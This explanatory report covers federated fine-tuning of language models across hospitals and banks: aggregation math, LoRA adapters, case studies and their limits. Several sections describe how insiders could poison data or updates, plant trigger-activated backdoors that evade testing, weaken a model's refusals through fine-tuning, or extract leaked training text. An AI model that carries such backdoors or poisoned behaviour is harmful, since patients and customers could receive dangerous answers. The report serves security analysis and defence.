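# Safety risks of fine-tuning language models across hospitals and banks without shared data

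## How institutions fine-tune one model without pooling their records

Federated learning lets several institutions train one machine-learning model by exchanging changes to the model while each keeps its own data. Hospitals and banks have begun to use it for large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft replies.

A general-purpose language model learns a good deal of medicine and finance from public sources, but its training data include few real discharge summaries or reports of suspicious payments. Institutions make up for this by fine-tuning a finished model, which means continuing its training on examples from their own field. Few of them could build such a model from scratch, so federated work on language models concentrates on fine-tuning, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Federated Large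 Language Models*. But the examples are spread across many institutions. A country may have thousands of patients with a disease while no single hospital has more than a few dozen. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, gives medical records as the classic case of data that stay at separate sites because of cost, privacy and regulation.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google as a way to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting any of it. A European Union (2025) briefing on data protection, *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, distinguishes this "cross-device" form from the "cross-silo" form, in which a small number of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, each hold a large store of data. The difference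 matters for safety because one hospital among five contributes, on average, a fifth of the result, while one phone among a million contributes almost nothing.

Training together can make institutions' models much more accurate than training alone. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Sherpa.ai, 2026) compared institutions training alone, institutions training together (federated training), and a single model trained on everyone's pooled data. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams, its best medical model averaged 65.9% correct when each institution trained alone, 71.4% with federated training and 74.0% with pooled data. On a test of sentiment in financial news, another model scored 69.1% alone, 86.3% federated and 87.2% pooled. However, Sherpa.ai was testing its own platform, and it simulated the five institutions on one machine by dividing up public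 datasets. In the medical tests, the simulated institutions differed in how often the right answer was A, B, C or D, which has little to do with how real hospitals differ. The study also measured only accuracy, memory and communication, not whether the fine-tuned models had become more likely to give dangerous answers.

### One training round

Each participating institution is a *member*. The *aggregator* is the server that combines the members' work, together with the organisation that runs it. Training proceeds in rounds:

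1. The aggregator sends the current shared model to the members.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records, for instance by going through them once.
3. Each member returns an *update*, the change that local training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour).
4. The aggregator combines the updates into a new shared model, which opens the next round.

Sherpa.ai ran four such rounds, and larger projects may run many more. After the last round, every member normally receives the finished model and can use it on its own premises.

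The standard rule for the fourth step is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. It takes a weighted average in which a member's weight is its share of all the training data:

p_k = N_k / ΣN

Here N_k is the number of training examples at member k, and ΣN is the total across all members. Each parameter's new value is the sum of the members' values, each multiplied by that member's weight. Because all members started from the same model, averaging their complete parameters gives the same result as averaging their changes and adding the average to the old model.

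Suppose four hospitals of unequal size take part. The table shows how one parameter, out of the millions in a real model, changes in a single round.

| Hospital | Training notes | Weight p_k | Value after local training | Weight × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| B | 30,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 15,000 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| D | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
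| Shared model | 100,000 | 1.00 | | **0.180** |

Hospital D's value differed by 0.60 from the 0.20 that B and C returned, but this moved the shared value by only 0.03. It would have been 0.150 if D had also returned 0.20. The same difference at hospital A would have moved the shared value by 0.30. By this measure, a small member has little influence, and A has as much as the other three together.

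This calculation assumes that members are honest. A member's weight limits its share of the average, but FedAvg does not limit the value the member sends. If D returned 8.0 instead of 0.80, the shared value would jump to 0.54, higher than any value A, B or C returned. The aggregator also has to accept the N_k that each member reports, because it cannot count records it never receives. D's value enters the average again in every round.

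Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not generally produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks began from different random parameters, but when they began from the same parameters, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone. This is why each round begins with everyone receiving the same model.

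### Adapters: sending less than one per cent

A modern language model has billions of parameters, so sending all of them back and forth every round would be slow and expensive. Members therefore usually train an *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, while the original model stays fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021).

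Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA. The width of 16 is the adapter's *rank*, which the institutions choose. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as the rank times the matrix's total number of inputs and outputs, which here is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% of the parameters in W.

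The savings grow with the size of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that fine-tuning produces from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. If four members each receive and return one such file per round, the traffic per round falls from 2.8 terabytes to 280 megabytes.

In a federation, the aggregator uses FedAvg to average A and B separately and leaves W unchanged. This introduces a small inaccuracy, because the product of two averages differs from the average of two products. For example, if two equally weighted members have A = B = 1 and A = B = 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but the product of their averages is 2 × 2 = 4. The method still works well enough to give results like Sherpa.ai's.

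The 0.78% figure measures only how much the members send. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 table, and adding it can shift every entry in W, so a small adapter can still alter the model's behaviour broadly. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), a paper on malicious members, notes that research on federated adapters has prioritised performance and efficiency, and that systematic study of their security remains limited.

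### Safety alignment, and why the aggregator cannot check the lessons

A language model trained only to continue text will continue nearly anything, including a request for help with a fraud. Developers therefore add *safety alignment*, training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. Each training example pairs an instruction with a response. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) sorts these pairs into three types. A normal pair has an ordinary question and a helpful answer. An aligned pair has a harmful request and a harmless response, such as a refusal, while an unaligned pair has a harmful request and an answer that complies with it.

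Aligned behavior is learned and stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge of grammar or pharmacology, so later training can weaken it. An adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged but adds to their effect, so it can also weaken alignment.

If a company fine-tunes a model on data it holds, its staff can search the files for unaligned pairs. An aggregator receives only a long list of numbers from each member, the net result of many small adjustments, without any record of which example caused which adjustment. Comparing members' updates is of limited help. Ye and colleagues point out that an honest member's data and data full of harmful answers both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. Both push the parameters in similar directions, so the updates look alike.

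The European Union briefing describes the same difficulty as one of data quality. A developer with pooled data can check whether sources are credible and records agree, but nobody in a federation can compare sources or examine the training data as a whole. The briefing suggests that the aggregator can instead ask members for statistics about their data, or test whether the shared model's predictions improve once it includes a given member's update. Both checks help catch careless errors, but a dishonest member can send false statistics, and a test of diagnostic accuracy will not show that the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

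Although the aggregator cannot simply read the training examples from an update, specialised attacks can still reconstruct some of them, and the briefing warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, defines two techniques that address this risk. *Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to let the aggregator learn only the combined result of the members' updates, typically their sum. *Differential privacy* adds noise so that the outcome of training would be almost equally likely with or without any one record, or any one person's records, which puts a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about them. Neither technique can establish whether an update teaches the model anything false or dangerous, and secure aggregation prevents the aggregator from inspecting individual updates.

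### Who could cause harm, and with what access

An *insider* is a person or organisation with legitimate access to some part of the process. The table lists the access each insider usually has, but contracts and technical controls can narrow it.

| Insider | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A member's employee | Patient or customer records, saved copies of the model, updates or system logs, depending on the job | Training examples, local software or the outgoing update, depending on the job |
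| A member | All its own records and every shared model it receives | Its data, its local training and its update |
| The aggregator | Each member's update in every round (only their sum under secure aggregation) and every shared model | The combining rule and the model that it sends to members |
| A supplier of the original model or the software | Its own product, plus anything that its software or hosting service collects | The starting model or the training code, for all members at once |

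Staff at a member institution have different access depending on their jobs. In *SoK*, a review of language models in healthcare, Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish clinicians and annotators, who handle records and comment on draft answers, from engineers, who look through saved models and updates while fixing faults, and from system administrators, who can reach storage, message buffers and server logs. They consider insiders the most serious practical threat because copying a file or opening a log is routine work and rarely sets off an alarm. Many of the exposures they describe are accidents, such as a log left unsecured.

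The aggregator's position is different because it handles material from everyone. The 2019 survey distinguishes a server operator who follows the rules but studies whatever passes through, known to specialists as "honest but curious", from one who also tampers with training. A protection against the first may fail against the second, so hospitals and banks need to know which one a supplier means when it promises that the aggregator "cannot see" their data.

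Suppliers are easy to overlook because they may never take part in a round. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes them in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. According to NIST, a supplier of model technology can add malicious code to a model, and an attacker who controls source code can alter the result without touching any institution's data. That source code includes the free third-party libraries on which most training software depends. A fault in the starting model reaches every member in the first step of the first round.

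Outsiders are also a risk, mostly because they can take over one of these positions. Tahera and colleagues mention intruders who intercept updates on the network and ransomware groups that target the aggregator, which holds models trained on many hospitals' records. A patient or customer who uses the finished system can only query it, but that can be enough to extract some private text.

### Harmful answers, planted behaviour and leaked text

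A federated model can go wrong in three ways, and a test for one may miss the others.

The most straightforward failure is *harmful output*, an answer that could injure a patient, cost a customer money, breach a duty to either or help someone do harm. A model might advise a person with chest pain to wait until morning, or explain to a fraudster how to get past an identity check. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a member's records may contain bad advice or fine-tuning may have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A tester who asks enough of the right questions has a fair chance of finding the problem, because ordinary questions can trigger it.

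Planted behaviour is deliberate. An attacker can put bad examples in the training data, which is called *poisoning*, or tamper directly with the update, which NIST calls model poisoning and describes as most common in federated learning and in attacks through suppliers. The result may be a single false fact, such as a wrong dose for one drug, or a *backdoor*, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase in a clinical note. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that lacks the trigger. NIST observes that a backdoor attack requires influence both during training and when the model is in use, since the trigger has to reach the model. An employee who writes some of the notes the model trains on and, later, some of the notes it reads could meet this requirement more easily than an outsider.

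A model can breach confidentiality even when its answers are correct. It can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce a patient's history or a customer's account details when prompted in a certain way. Text can also leak from the updates shared during training, before there is a finished model to test. Refusing harmful requests does little to prevent either kind of leak, because a request to complete a sentence from a discharge summary may look harmless.

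## Hospitals: adapting a model to clinical notes

Hospital staff record much of what they know about a patient as free text, such as "started metoprolol 25 mg twice daily for palpitations, no chest pain". A program that checks for drug interactions cannot use that sentence until its contents are in separate fields. Clinical information extraction does this conversion automatically. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (January 2026, since revised), Li, Chen and colleagues at Yale and partner universities tested whether hospitals could train a language model for this task together, using a system called Fed-MedLoRA.

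The model performs two tasks. In entity recognition, it marks every problem, treatment, test and drug in a note, labeling metoprolol as a drug and chest pain as a problem. In relation extraction, it attaches details to those entities using 16 labels, such as strength, frequency and negation. It links "25 mg" to metoprolol as a strength and "no" to chest pain as a negation.

### Real notes, simulated hospitals

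Li and colleagues used five collections of text, which human annotators had marked up by hand.

| Cohort | Source | Training documents | Test documents | Entities in the test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIMIC-III | Intensive-care records, Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 25 | 25 | 6,455 |
| MTSamples | Public collection of sample medical transcriptions | 96 | 50 | 3,882 |
| UTP | UT Physicians, Texas | 65 | 50 | 6,500 |
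| I2B2 | Partners Healthcare and Beth Israel Deaconess | none | 50 | 3,849 |
| Yale | Yale New Haven Health | none | 4 | 488 |

Most of these notes came from real patients, but no hospital took part as a member. The researchers held all the datasets themselves, which let them also train a comparison model on pooled data. They gave each simulated member one dataset and ran two rounds of training, first with MIMIC-III and MTSamples as members and then with UTP as a third. They used I2B2 and Yale only to test the models on unfamiliar notes. Some of the I2B2 notes come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, so that dataset is less unfamiliar than it looks.

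The Yale test was very small: 291 sentences from four de-identified records, containing 44 drug mentions. It covered entities and left out relations.

Li and colleagues started from two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second is a modified Llama, so the two results are not very independent. Both models are now old. Hughes (2026) reported in December that Google had launched MedGemma 2, an open model trained to parse health records (*Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*).

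Members trained rank-16 adapters with about 42 million parameters, half a per cent of the model. This cut total traffic in the two-member experiment from 239 gigabytes to 1.25. Li and colleagues report the saving as 98.5% in their introduction and 99.48% in their results, and the file sizes support the higher figure. Training needed about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single consumer card can supply, so a hospital could plausibly train the adapters on its own premises.

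### Weighting members by their results on five records

Plain Fed-MedLoRA averages the adapters with FedAvg. A second version, Fed-MedLoRA+, also takes account of how well each member's adapter works. The aggregator keeps a few annotated records of its own (five in these experiments) and runs each member's model on them. It then measures the loss l_k, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse, and sets the member's weight to

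w_k = N_k e^(−l_k) / Σ N_i e^(−l_i)

If all the losses are equal, this method is the same as FedAvg. In the earlier example with four hospitals, D held 5% of the notes. If D's loss is 1 higher than everyone else's, its weight drops from 5% to 1.9%. That helps with a careless member, but like FedAvg, the method doesn't limit the value D sends. If D returned 8.0 for the parameter in that example, the shared value would still reach 0.30, compared with 0.18 with D's original value.

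The five records test only extraction, so an adapter that had also learned to answer dangerous requests could keep its full weight. The method also requires the aggregator to examine each member's adapter separately, which ordinary secure aggregation is designed to prevent. A hospital group that wants both protections would need additional cryptography to run the check on hidden updates.

Still, the adaptive weights made little difference. On MIMIC-III, they raised the entity score from 0.847 to 0.850 and the relation score from 0.850 to 0.860. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Yale group, compared four ways of combining one set of trained adapters and found that the average scores differed by at most 0.27 points out of 100.

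### How much the hospitals gain

The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's extractions that are correct) with recall (the share of the true items that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. Strict scoring accepts an entity only if the model marks exactly the right words and gives them the right type, while lenient scoring accepts overlapping words. The table gives strict scores for the Llama model in the two-member experiment.

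| Fine-tuning | MIMIC-III entities | MIMIC-III relations | I2B2 entities | I2B2 relations | Yale entities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.345 | 0.203 | 0.330 | 0.096 | 0.397 |
| One member alone (average) | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.801 | 0.667 | not reported |
| Fed-MedLoRA | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.693 | 0.708 |
| Fed-MedLoRA+ | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Pooled data | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.746 | 0.732 |

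On MIMIC-III, keeping the data separate barely lowered performance, with Fed-MedLoRA+ scoring within 0.007 of the model trained on pooled data on both tasks. But the rise from 0.345 to 0.850 came mostly from fine-tuning itself, since a single member training alone already averaged 0.803.

The relation scores, 0.648 alone and 0.860 together, are weaker evidence for federation than they seem. For the "alone" score, Li and colleagues trained one model per dataset, tested each on every test set and averaged the results, so the 0.648 includes a model that had never seen a MIMIC-III note. This average doesn't show a hospital deciding whether to join if the shared model would beat its own model on its own patients.

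Cao and colleagues compared a shared adapter with members' own adapters on entity recognition, again with simulated members and with adapters that had already trained on public biomedical text. After 30 local training steps of eight examples each, the shared adapter was 3.6 points better with one base model and 4.1 points better with the other. After 120 steps, it was 0.2 points better with the first and 0.7 points worse with the second. So in this experiment, federation helped members that had done little training and made almost no difference to the rest. The benefit also varied between datasets. At 60 steps, the shared Llama adapter was 11 points better than the local one on MIMIC-III but 1.5 points worse on UTP. Boutros lists this kind of imbalance among the trade-offs of federated learning. Cao and colleagues advise institutions to test both adapters on their own data, which seems right.

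Adding a new member can reduce accuracy on an existing member's data. When UTP joined, the Fed-MedLoRA+ relation score on MIMIC-III fell from 0.860 to 0.771, while the pooled model's score fell by only 0.016. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause was differences in entity types and noise in the annotations. Nobody in this experiment was dishonest, so an aggregator that treated a fall in accuracy as a sign of sabotage would have raised a false alarm.

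Missing labels did more damage. In another run, UTP supplied entity labels but no relation labels, as a hospital with few annotators might, and the relation score on its own notes dropped from 0.913 to 0.772.

### How a missed drug can injure a patient

Li and colleagues read 200 of Fed-MedLoRA's entity errors. In 90, the model had marked too many or too few words (a boundary error), in 72 it had missed an entity altogether, and in 34 it had found the right words but given them the wrong type. Some errors fall into more than one category. Many of the boundary errors look harmless. In one, the model marked "His urine and serum tox screens" as a single test where the annotators had marked two.

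Other errors could change treatment. One laboratory line recorded a negative blood test for ASA (aspirin), and the model labelled ASA as a drug. Software that used this label could add aspirin to the medication list of a patient who had tested negative for it.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a note records that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the model misses it, a program that builds the medication list from extracted fields will leave warfarin off and won't check new prescriptions against it. If a doctor then prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, no warning appears, and the patient may bleed internally. Relation errors can do similar harm. If the model misses the "no" in "no penicillin allergy", the patient may get a worse antibiotic. If it attaches the wrong strength to a drug, someone may copy the wrong dose.

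Such an error does not always reach the patient, because a doctor or pharmacist can still read the original note, which may mention the drug several times. But hospitals use extraction so that staff need not read everything. *Applications of Federated Large Language Model for Adverse Drug Reactions Prediction* (Guo and Choo, 2025) lists drug interactions among the causes of adverse reactions. It notes that the US reporting system received over 1.25 million reports of serious adverse events in 2022, including nearly 175,000 deaths, although a report does not prove that the drug caused the event.

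An overall F1 score is a very poor measure of this risk. Drugs make up 1,021 of the 6,455 entities in the MIMIC-III test. A model that missed every drug but made no other errors would have a recall of 0.842 and an F1 of 0.914, above the 0.850 that Fed-MedLoRA+ achieved. Negations are rarer, at 614 of 7,447 relations, and a model that missed them all could still have an F1 of 0.957. Fed-MedLoRA+ surely does not fail this badly, and Li and colleagues give scores for each type of entity in a supplement. A hospital should look at those scores and at recall first.

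Recall was weakest on unfamiliar notes. At Yale, the best federated model found 85.6% of the 488 entities under lenient scoring, so it missed about 70. If its recall was the same for drugs, it missed about six of the 44 drug mentions.

### Curious members, but no malicious ones

Li and colleagues also tried a privacy variant. Before sending its adapter, each member scales it down if it exceeds a fixed size, C, and then adds random noise to every number. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is an adjustable setting. The strict entity score on MIMIC-III fell from 0.847 to 0.842 with σ at 0.005, and to 0.789 with σ at 0.01.

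These figures show the drawbacks of the noise but not how well it protects privacy. Li and colleagues ran no attack to test whether the noise stops anyone from recovering text, and they state that they claim no formal differential-privacy guarantee. To get one, they would have to specify how members take part and how often they train, then add up the privacy lost over all the rounds. A hospital therefore cannot conclude that σ = 0.005 is safe just because its drawbacks are small. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adapters may leak training data, and they leave secure aggregation and stronger forms of differential privacy to future work.

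The design assumes that members and the aggregator are honest but curious ("semi-honest" in the paper). This excludes a member that poisons its data or tampers with its update, and Li and colleagues tested neither. They also did not test whether the tuned Llama model gives harmful answers, for example when a nurse asks about a dose. That gap matters less while the model only fills in fields in the background, but it would matter a good deal in the question-answering and summarising systems they propose as next steps.

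Li and colleagues also list practical limitations: unreliable networks, different hardware at each site, coordination between institutions and local rules on data. These problems do not arise in a simulation, and Li and colleagues call for trials in working hospitals to study them.

### How far practice has gone

A search of arXiv, PubMed Central, recent news and the wider web, up to early December 2026, found no federated language model in routine clinical use. The published projects are all at earlier stages. The search was limited, however, and a hospital can use such a model without publishing anything about it. Guo and Choo similarly found that in the narrower field of adverse drug reactions, federated language models were at an early stage, with few documented uses.

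The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) runs the closest project. According to NCI's *Federated learning* (2026), the institute spent 2025 testing the connections between its own network and three cancer centres. In 2026 it is funding four centres to fine-tune LoRA adapters for MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and combine them across sites. The resulting model is meant to match cancer patients with clinical trials. The project uses the same basic technique as Fed-MedLoRA, with real institutions taking part. NCI's conference notice, *Federated Foundational Models* (2026), calls the consortium FLAIMME and lists predicting treatment response as another of its tasks. Neither page reports a model in use with patients.

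Several other projects train on structured data, meaning coded fields such as diagnoses and test results, instead of free-text clinical notes. The Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres, was "road-testing" eight research projects in March 2026 (Fred Hutch, 2026). Dana-Farber, another member, describes the data as structured and de-identified, covering more than a million patients. One of the eight projects involves a language model. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes researchers fine-tuning it to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results. Because it learns from coded records, it does not have to interpret doctors' prose.

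Event-sequence models are easy to confuse with language models because they predict the next medical event much as a language model predicts the next word. They can be wrong about a patient's future, but they do not write advice that someone might follow. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) used past intensive-care stays of about 122,000 patients from Chicago and Boston. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reports that federated training came close to pooled training across 12 prediction tasks and helped most where a hospital had little data of its own. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with notes.

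Simpler models that produce a risk score are not necessarily closer to deployment. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They validated their system on one real dataset, divided into parts, and on synthetic patients, and say deployment at several hospitals is ongoing. In imaging, the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* cites federated work on simpler models, such as those that analyse COVID-19 scans. It finds that large models combining images and text are difficult to scale because they require heavy communication between sites and because the sites differ. Canada's national platform for federated health data was still in development in October 2026, according to the Digital Health Discovery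 Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that already uses a language model assistant. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and to draft or summarise notes. The hospital runs a 235-billion-parameter model on its own premises, and the assistant looks up the patient's record when someone asks a question. This setup keeps records inside the hospital, needs no partner institutions, and lets the hospital use a model about 30 times the size of those in the Fed-MedLoRA experiments.

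## Banks: fraud detection and shared financial models

Bank payment records, unlike clinical notes, are already divided into fields such as amount, time, sender, recipient and country. So when 13 international banks tested federated learning for fraud detection in 2025, they did not need or use a language model.

### Swift's trial with artificial payments

Swift, a member-owned cooperative whose network connects more than 11,500 banks and other institutions, led the experiments. The participants, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, jointly trained a model to spot anomalous payments, using data from ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reported that the model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

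Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) set out the design in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* before the trial began. Training follows the usual rounds, with Swift running the server. Each bank starts with a copy of an anomaly-detection model that Swift has already trained, then trains it on its own payments, including past ones labelled as fraud.

The server runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. Secure aggregation keeps Swift from seeing which bank contributed what, so banks have less reason to worry that Swift's staff will work out how much fraud they suffer. Neither protection helps if the starting model is faulty, and Swift supplies that model as well as running the server.

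Microsoft's *Swift innovates with Azure confidential computing to help secure global financial transactions*, which covers Swift's earlier work with a different partner, also describes an anomaly-detection model for transaction data. Such a model flags payments and does not generate text, so it cannot give a customer bad advice or explain how to pass an identity check. Its mistakes are missed frauds and legitimate payments flagged as suspicious.

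"Twice as effective" is hard to interpret because Swift's announcement doesn't include the underlying rates. Detection could have risen from 10% of frauds to 20%, or from 45% to 90%. False alarms matter as much. If 1,000 of ten million payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments will flag about 10,000 honest payments, more than 12 for every fraud it catches.

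Whoever generates artificial transactions decides what fraud looks like and how it spreads across banks. If each artificial scheme involves several banks, a model that learns from all of them may have a larger advantage than it would on real payments. Swift planned a second phase with more participants and real transactions, but a brief search in December 2026 found no report of it.

In another part of the experiments, banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. Averaging models cannot replace this, because each bank sees only one side of a fraudulent payment. The victim's bank sees an unusual transfer, while the recipient's bank sees an account that fills and empties within the hour. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* uses the term *vertical* federated learning for cases where members hold different information about the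 same customers, and gives a joint money-laundering investigation as an example. In *horizontal* federated learning, members hold the same type of record about different customers. FedAvg is suited to the horizontal kind and does not combine the two banks' records of a payment.

### Taiwan's shared language model

Sixteen Taiwanese financial institutions began a project in April 2026 that does involve a language model. CTBC Financial Holding leads it through the Taiwan FinTech Alliance, and the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), Taiwan's financial regulator, supervises it. Retail Banker International, citing Bloomberg, put the cost at T$40 million to T$70 million (roughly $1.3 million to $2.3 million). The alliance is adapting an open-source model and has ruled out Chinese platforms. It says general-purpose models often lack local financial knowledge.

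It is unclear whether the members' customer data are used. Retail Banker International lists three sources of training data: information specific to the sector, regulatory material from the FSC, and the digital ministry's "Sovereign AI" database, which is meant to teach the model local language and culture. "Information specific to the sector" could mean published product terms or the banks' own files. The account does not mention customer records, whether pooled or kept local, or federated training. The project is therefore evidence that competing banks will build a language model together, but not that they will do so by exchanging updates.

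The alliance planned a prototype for the third quarter of 2026 and a finished model by the end of the year, first for banking and later for insurance and securities. In October, *金管會主委下周立院報告！提6大工作重點 金融語言模型明年公開* (顏, 2026), an article on the news site NOWnews, covered the FSC chair's written report to the legislature. Its headline says the model will become public in 2027. The institutions could still finish the model in December as planned and publish it later.

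Taiwanese companies are also trying other ways to avoid sharing customer records. When the alliance opened, its member E.SUN Financial proposed a "clean room" for joint work on data from several institutions. According to 陳, a reporter for the news site cnyes, this would be a closed physical and digital space that admits only authorised staff and keeps all personal data out. Cathay Financial Holdings (2026) fine-tuned small open models without using customer records. It trained them on entirely synthetic questions to recognise what a customer wants, such as a mortgage balance or help with a card payment. Cathay reports accuracy close to that of leading proprietary models. For simple tasks like these, a bank may gain little from a federation.

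### Finance and medicine in one benchmark

Sherpa.ai, which sells federated learning software, published its benchmark in May 2026. The benchmark used the same procedure for two medical and two financial language tasks. The medical tasks are MedQA and MedMCQA, which is a set of questions from medical entrance exams. In the financial tasks, the model classifies text as positive, negative or neutral for an investor. Financial PhraseBank uses sentences from financial news, and FiQA-SA uses headlines and short social media posts.

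The study tested nine models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, seven of them on the financial tasks. The table shows the combination that did best with federated training on each task. The last column gives the highest average that any model reached when the five simulated institutions trained alone. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Alone | Federated | Pooled | Best alone, any model |
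|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA | II-Medical-8B | 65.9 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| MedMCQA | II-Medical-8B | 59.3 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 59.3 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| FiQA-SA | Gemma-2-9B | 70.2 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 85.6 |

The study covers 96 combinations of model, adapter type and task. In all 96, the federated model scored higher than the average model trained by a single institution, and it usually scored close to one trained on pooled data. The largest shortfall was on MedMCQA, where the medical model FineMedLM-o1 scored 52.7% with federated training and 64.6% with pooled data.

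On FiQA-SA, federated training beat pooled training in 13 of 21 combinations. It would be surprising if keeping data apart improved results, and the difference may well be chance. Sherpa.ai generally ran its experiments with one fixed random seed, so the results do not show how much scores would vary between training runs.

In finance, the gain from federated training depends heavily on the kind of adapter. Besides LoRA, Sherpa.ai tested IA3, which learns only multipliers for some of the signals inside the model and sends roughly a hundredth as much data. On FiQA-SA, the small Gemma-3-4B model with LoRA scored 71.1% when trained alone and 88.0% when federated, a gain of about 17 points. With IA3, it scored 85.6% alone and 86.8% federated, so a bank already using IA3 would have gained only about one point by joining.

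The way Sherpa.ai divided the data probably explains part of this. It gave each institution a different mix of positive, negative and neutral examples, then tested every model on the same mixed set. An institution with mostly positive news could learn to answer "positive" too often and score lower as a result, whereas a real bank would test a model on its own material. Each institution also had little data, since Financial PhraseBank has 4,840 sentences and five equal shares would hold fewer than 1,000 each. Cao and colleagues found with clinical notes that the benefit of a shared adapter shrank as members trained longer on their own data, and large banks might see something similar.

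In both financial tasks, the models chose among three labels for short public texts. Neither task resembles work that could badly hurt a customer, such as answering questions about a loan or reading a report of a suspicious payment. Sherpa.ai also left defences against leakage out of scope, so it tested no attack and did not evaluate differential privacy, secure aggregation or trusted hardware.

FlowerTune, a 2025 benchmark with a leaderboard, has tracks for finance, medicine, coding and general language. It compares more training set-ups than Sherpa.ai does. According to Sherpa.ai's paper, its results on demanding medical and financial tasks remain well behind those of the strongest proprietary and specialised models.

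Banks have had software for such projects since at least 2023, when WeBank, a Chinese online bank, introduced FATE-LLM, an early industrial framework for federated language models. But the release of FATE-LLM does not show that any bank has used it to train a language model on customers' records.

### Members that compete

Banks' interests conflict more directly than hospitals' do. Hospitals may compete for patients, but one gains little when another misreads a prescription. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), an abstract that promotes a British data-sharing scheme, describes criminals moving to smaller banks, payment companies and others with weaker controls when one bank tightens its checks. A bank with excellent fraud detection therefore pushes some fraud towards its rivals, and it gives up part of that advantage if it helps to train a model they can also use.

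Banks still cooperate against fraud. In 2004, the British company Jaywing started a scheme that brought major banks together to share data on fraudulent applications. Victims at one bank often send money to accounts at another, so even a well-defended bank has reason to want better detection elsewhere. For *Leading with Trust*, Aerni (2026) interviewed the moderator of a Swiss industry session that discussed federated learning for areas where banks "are not necessarily competitors". The ideas, which included shared access to expert datasets that contain nothing confidential, were proposals rather than working systems.

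Competition also creates a temptation to contribute little and collect the finished model anyway. An aggregator that never sees the records will struggle to notice. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, propose paying members according to how well their updates agree. In one version, each member reports only whether training moved each parameter up or down. The rule compares two members on the same parameter, then compares their reports on two unrelated parameters:

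reward = (1 if they match on the same parameter, otherwise 0) − (1 if they match on the unrelated parameters, otherwise 0)

The subtraction cancels the matches that chance would produce. Suppose that up and down are equally likely and that two honest banks each find the right direction 80% of the time. They match on the same parameter with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on unrelated parameters with probability 0.50, so each bank's average reward is 0.18. A bank that sends random directions matches half the time in both cases, so its average reward is 0. A bank that reverses every direction matches an honest one on the same parameter 32% of the time, so its average reward is −0.18.

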